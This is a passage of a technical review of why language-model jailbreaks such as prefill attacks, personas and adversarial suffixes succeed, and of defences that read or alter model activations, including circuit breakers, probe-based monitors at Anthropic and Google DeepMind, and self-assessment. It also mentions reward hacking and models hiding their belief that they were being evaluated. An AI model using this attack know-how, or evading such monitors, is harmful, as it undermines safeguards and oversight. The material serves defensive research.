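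A cruder experiment shows why the control was necessary. Replacing all the activations at the start of the reply with those from harmful prompts restored refusal completely, but so did using activations from harmless prompts, because the replacement itself disrupted the attack.

These results favour the view that the concept of harm is outweighed rather than unused, at least for prefill attacks on small models. Kwon also tried to identify what outweighs it. In a version of the model without safety training, blocking attention from the early reply to the supplied words cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere had no such effect. The concept therefore seems to be outweighed by the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. This fits Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives and Haiku's difficulty in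 stopping mid-sentence.

Models that reason at length before they answer have more opportunity to act on what they recognise, but their tendency to refuse can still drop just before the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the written reasoning of several models with incomplete safety training. Refusal scores stayed about as high as in well-aligned models for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end it. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal, so results from ordinary chat models may not transfer to reasoning models. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes how jailbreaks interact with this kind of reasoning as an open question.

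Almost all of this evidence comes from open models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from the newer Qwen3-8B, but no one seems to have published comparable measurements for the leading closed models of late 2026.

### One family or several

The results of two large comparisons appear to conflict on whether different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. In one, Ball and colleagues calculated a vector for each type by averaging the difference between the model's activations with and without the jailbreak. Subtracting one type's vector usually stopped the other types too. Among attempts that had all succeeded before, the average success rate fell to 14% or less with every jailbreak vector, but only to between 57% and 71% with random vectors. The jailbreak vectors also resembled each other, with cosine similarities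 mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

Vectors like these can arise even if the jailbreaks share only the effect of preventing refusal. Suppose three numbers describe the activations: the refusal signal, a trace of method A and a trace of method B. A direct request gives (1, 0, 0). The same request gives (0, 1, 0) with method A and (0, 0, 1) with method B. The jailbreak vectors are then (−1, 1, 0) for A and (−1, 0, 1) for B, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Subtracting A's vector from the activations under method B gives (1, −1, 1), which fully restores the refusal signal. The transfer that Ball and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that jailbreaks have a common effect, but weak evidence that they produce it in the same way.

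Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict from the prompt's last token whether each attempt would work on a given model. On methods in the training set, accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two, where guessing would score 50%. When they left one method out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, did consistently better.

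Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. They also changed the activations in the directions the probes indicated, and this raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers. The probes had therefore detected something that affects behaviour. Probes with a hidden layer guided these changes better than linear probes.

The poor transfer may have a simpler cause, however. Success rates vary widely between methods, with a median of 4% and a maximum of 40% on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe could therefore score well by recognising which method produced a prompt, but that shortcut would be useless or misleading for methods absent from its training data. Researchers could rule this out by training on equal numbers of successes and failures from each method. Kirch and colleagues also accept that universal features may exist in a form that their probes can't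 detect.

Even so, the result challenges the view that a single refusal signal explains every jailbreak. If the signal at the end of the prompt settled the outcome, a probe trained on some jailbreak methods should also work on the rest. One reason it may not, suggested by Kwon's experiments, is that the model makes part of the decision during the first words of its reply. Researchers could check this by calculating the refusal direction from plain requests only, then testing how well it predicts success within each method, both at the end of the prompt and a few words into the reply.

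Jailbreaks therefore seem to result from several different faults. Some disguises stop the model from recognising harm, while personas and prefills leave that recognition largely intact but stop it from determining the reply. Training a model to recognise harm in code and other unusual formats should help against the disguises but much less against prefills. Strengthening refusal in general should help against most types, but if Joad and colleagues are right that all refusal directions act as one control, it would also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

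## Defences that act on a language model's internal representations

A chat model can recognise a harmful request and still comply, because once it has begun an answer it tends to carry on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training is partly to blame, because it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If they are right, the repair is to train the model on replies that begin badly and then recover. Other defences change the model's activations, or read them and stop the reply. Each of these is best compared with a defence that assumes nothing about the inside of the model.

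### Refusing after a bad start

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer, and compared chat models with their base versions, which had no safety training. At each token of the answer, they measured the difference between the two models' predictions for the next token:

D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the chat model's probability for token *v*, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the predictions are identical. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

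A refusal at the start is enough to make even a base model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token),

and training can bring this close to zero by reducing the first factor alone. An attacker who supplies the first token then faces almost no resistance. The usual training data does little to prevent this, because people don't naturally write replies that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't help much either, since a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to learn from.

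To deepen the training, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request. Otherwise it came after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* chosen at random from 1 to 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

0.2 × [−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y′ | x′)],

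averaged over the examples. Here *x′* is a harmless instruction and *y′* is the original model's own answer to it, so the second term preserves the model's usual behaviour.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
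| Unusual sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The first two rows measure behaviour close to what the examples taught directly. The other rows are a better test of the diagnosis, because neither attack was in the training data and both work mainly by getting the model past its opening refusal. However, the "before" model received no extra training, so a fairer comparison would be a model trained on the same 256 requests with the refusal always first.

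The diagnosis also led to a second prediction. If safety depends on the first few tokens, limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for those tokens should preserve safety when an attacker fine-tunes the model to remove it. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a strong constraint on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, the rate rose to only 4.6%. The constrained model learned harmless tasks nearly as well, except that it scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on mathematics problems. This is better evidence than the first repair provides, because the choice of which tokens to protect followed from the diagnosis.

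*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested whether a model still represents harm later in its reply by inserting the markers that normally open the model's turn partway through the reply and probing the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as they grew longer, and the signal was much clearer at the inserted markers than at the last token of the reply. The model therefore seems to keep representing harm long after safety training has stopped affecting its output, which again points to a weak connection between its concept of harm and refusal.

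Training methods that don't use recovery examples can also build that connection. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, with a staged version. The staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies about 2.7 times as strongly, and the resulting models resisted prefill attacks better. Depth therefore seems to protect against prefills, though a developer might achieve it without having Qi and colleagues' diagnosis in mind.

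### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its harmful internal states intact. Attacks can take many forms, but to succeed, they must all make the model write harmful text. A defence that disrupts the activations producing this text should therefore work against new attacks too.

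The method needs a set of harmful texts and a set of texts on which the model should behave as before. Zou and colleagues often removed the request from the harmful texts and kept only the answer, because a model that reads the request may refuse internally and never enter the state they want to disrupt. They kept a frozen copy of the model and trained the other copy to minimise

c₁ × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + c₂ × ‖g_new − g_old‖,

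where *h* stands for the activations on harmful text and *g* for those on harmless text. The first term reaches zero when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. For example, activations of (3, 4) could become (4, −3). The second term penalises any change on harmless text. At the start of training all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two terms count equally. The loss does not teach the model to refuse, so an interrupted reply may simply become incoherent.

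The researchers compared the result with R2D2, a version of the same model, Mistral-7B, that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial suffixes:

| Test on Mistral-7B | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Requests in other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Prefill | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Directly altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
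| Average harmful compliance, ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Score on a conversation benchmark | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2 resisted the attack used in its training slightly better than circuit breakers did, but it was far weaker against prefill attacks. Similarly, KataGo's adversarial training protected it mainly against rings like those it had trained on. Circuit breakers resisted the two kinds of attack more evenly, as the diagnosis predicts. But the rest of R2D2's training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting on activations.

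Circuit breakers also worked in a model that accepts images. They reduced compliance by 84% when attackers altered images by projected gradient descent to elicit harmful answers. However, the method increased refusals in ordinary conversations from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B. Scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the increase in refusals.

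The evidence that the method finds a general state of harmfulness is weaker. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in another category depended largely on how similar the two were. Training on cybercrime, for instance, generalised less well than training on broader categories. They also showed that the activations for one prefilled harmful reply began to diverge from the original model's at layer 10. Since they had trained layers 10 and 20 to diverge, this confirms that the training worked, but not that it found a general state of harmfulness.

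Their most informative comparison is between circuit breakers and probes. They trained probes on the same two sets of text and stopped the reply as soon as a probe flagged any token, with about the same false alarm rate as circuit breakers. Across five settings, Mistral's average harmful compliance fell from 80.6% to 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a multilayer probe, and 11.2% with circuit breakers. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 32.6% to 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1%, respectively.

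A linear probe achieved 80% to 89% of the improvement without changing the model. Most of the benefit may come from checking for harm throughout the reply, with rerouting adding a smaller gain. But the attackers in this test didn't know about the probes, so the probes had an easier task. A text classifier trained on the same data would have been another useful baseline, because it could also check every token.

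### Perturbing activations without naming a concept

Latent adversarial training makes fewer assumptions. Instead of prompts that make a model fail, it searches for small changes to the activations that do so. Stephen Casper and colleagues used the approach in 2024, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a version aimed at particular behaviours. Let *f* be the model's earlier layers and *g* its later ones. In outline, training looks for weights that minimise

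max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

averaged over the examples. Here δ is the change to the activations, ε limits its size, and L measures how far the output is from the desired reply *y*. In the targeted version, projected gradient descent finds the δ that best elicits a specific harmful reply. The model then learns to give a harmless reply despite it, and a separate set of ordinary examples preserves its usefulness.

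Nobody has to name the concept, as a simple example shows. Suppose the later layers refuse whenever *w* · *h* + *b* is positive, where *h* is the model's internal representation of the request. The length of *w* is 2, and a harmful request scores 1.5. The most damaging change to *h* of length 1 points directly away from *w* and lowers the score by 2, to −0.5, so the model complies. To withstand this change, the model has to raise the original score above 2 or make its later layers less sensitive. The gradient gives the direction of the change, whether that direction represents harm, refusal or the tendency to continue a sentence. The developer still has to supply examples of harmful and harmless replies, but doesn't need to know how the network represents the difference.

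This generality has drawbacks. Some of the training may go towards resisting altered activations that no prompt can produce. A real jailbreak may also change the activations by more than ε. And if the training succeeds, the developer learns little about which fault it repaired. Because the method doesn't rely on a diagnosis, it is a good baseline for defences that do. Zou and colleagues did not include it among their baselines, so their results can't show whether targeting harmful states works better than training against whatever changes an optimiser finds.

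### Probes in Anthropic's classifiers

A monitor leaves the model unchanged and blocks or reports what it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the model's input and output text rather than its internal representations. One language model checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply as it appears. Developers train both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

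Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a linear probe to this design. The probe reads activations from every layer of the protected model, which computes them anyway. They estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Labels are a difficulty for a probe that has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful reply often has a harmless opening. If harmful and harmless replies share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position by

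w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where z_t is the averaged score at position *t* and the sum runs over all positions *s*. With just two positions, scored −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can thus give a harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply carries a heavy penalty.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful answers. It did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

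Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifiers' scores. This is some evidence that the activations add information. But the probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the larger text classifier was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The probe may have helped because it drew on a more capable model, rather than because activations contain information missing from the text.

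In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a text classifier. Red-teamers, people hired to look for weaknesses, attacked this system and three without a probe:

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
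| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if a single method obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no one found a method that worked on all eight against the system with the probe.

The probe clearly saves compute, since it escalated only about 5.5% of real traffic. The gain in robustness is much less certain, because the last row of the table is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the system in the row above, red-teamers would have found 1.7 weaknesses on average in that many attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The largest drop in the table came from giving a text classifier both sides of the conversation, which did not require diagnosing the model's internals.

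### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to classify because they resemble legitimate questions about security and programming. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these probes use only the prompt's activations, taken from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

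Kramár and colleagues wanted to train probes on short prompts and use them on prompts of up to a million tokens, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the score of a long prompt. Suppose each token in a harmful passage of ten tokens scores 8 and every other token scores −0.1. The average is 0.71 in a prompt of 100 tokens, which the probe flags, but −0.09 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which it misses. The version they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which is 8 for both prompts here.

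They compared the probes with Gemini models that received the text and an instruction to judge it. All prompts in the test differed in type from those used for training:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | Missed attacks, new disguises | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
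| Attention probe | 0.3% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with instruction | 0.7% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instruction | 0.3% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with instruction | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The last column also covers tests that the table doesn't show. It weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks because real attacks are rare.

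The attention probe already weights some tokens more than others, but using the highest-scoring window reduced its miss rate on long prompts from 87.9% to 3.0%. Gemini's activations therefore contained the information, and the first two probes combined it badly.

The selected probe was slightly less accurate overall than the best text-based classifier but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but twice as many attacks in new disguises. The disguises may stop Gemini from representing the harm, or they may remove cues that the probe learned to rely on. Flash detected many of these attacks when told to look for them, which favours the second explanation, although the instruction may have changed what the model represented.

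When Kramár and colleagues used Flash only for the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about, the error was lower than with either method alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. These estimates are very uncertain, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The results still informed Google DeepMind's decision to use such probes in production. Attackers have weakened defences of this kind by adapting to them, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

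### Asking the model, or translating its activations

A monitor can reuse the protected model's computation without training a probe. In Zhang, Xia and colleagues' *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude rates the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more tokens. The method doesn't require knowing where Claude represents harm, and it should improve as Claude does.

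On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text-based classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier gave high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they can't be compared directly with the results for probes. Anthropic uses the assessments to find misuse and to decide which conversations people should review. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking replies automatically. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Researchers could test whether a probe adds anything to self-assessment by comparing the two on the same model and conversations, at the same false-positive rate.

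Self-assessment depends on the model reporting honestly, which matters more when the model is misbehaving. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training or testing by cheating on the task. Goodfire argues that probes can detect this behaviour in real time. Someone must still choose the concept to probe for in advance.

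Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid that requirement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how one copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Because training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

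In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team says it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. It reasons that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more.
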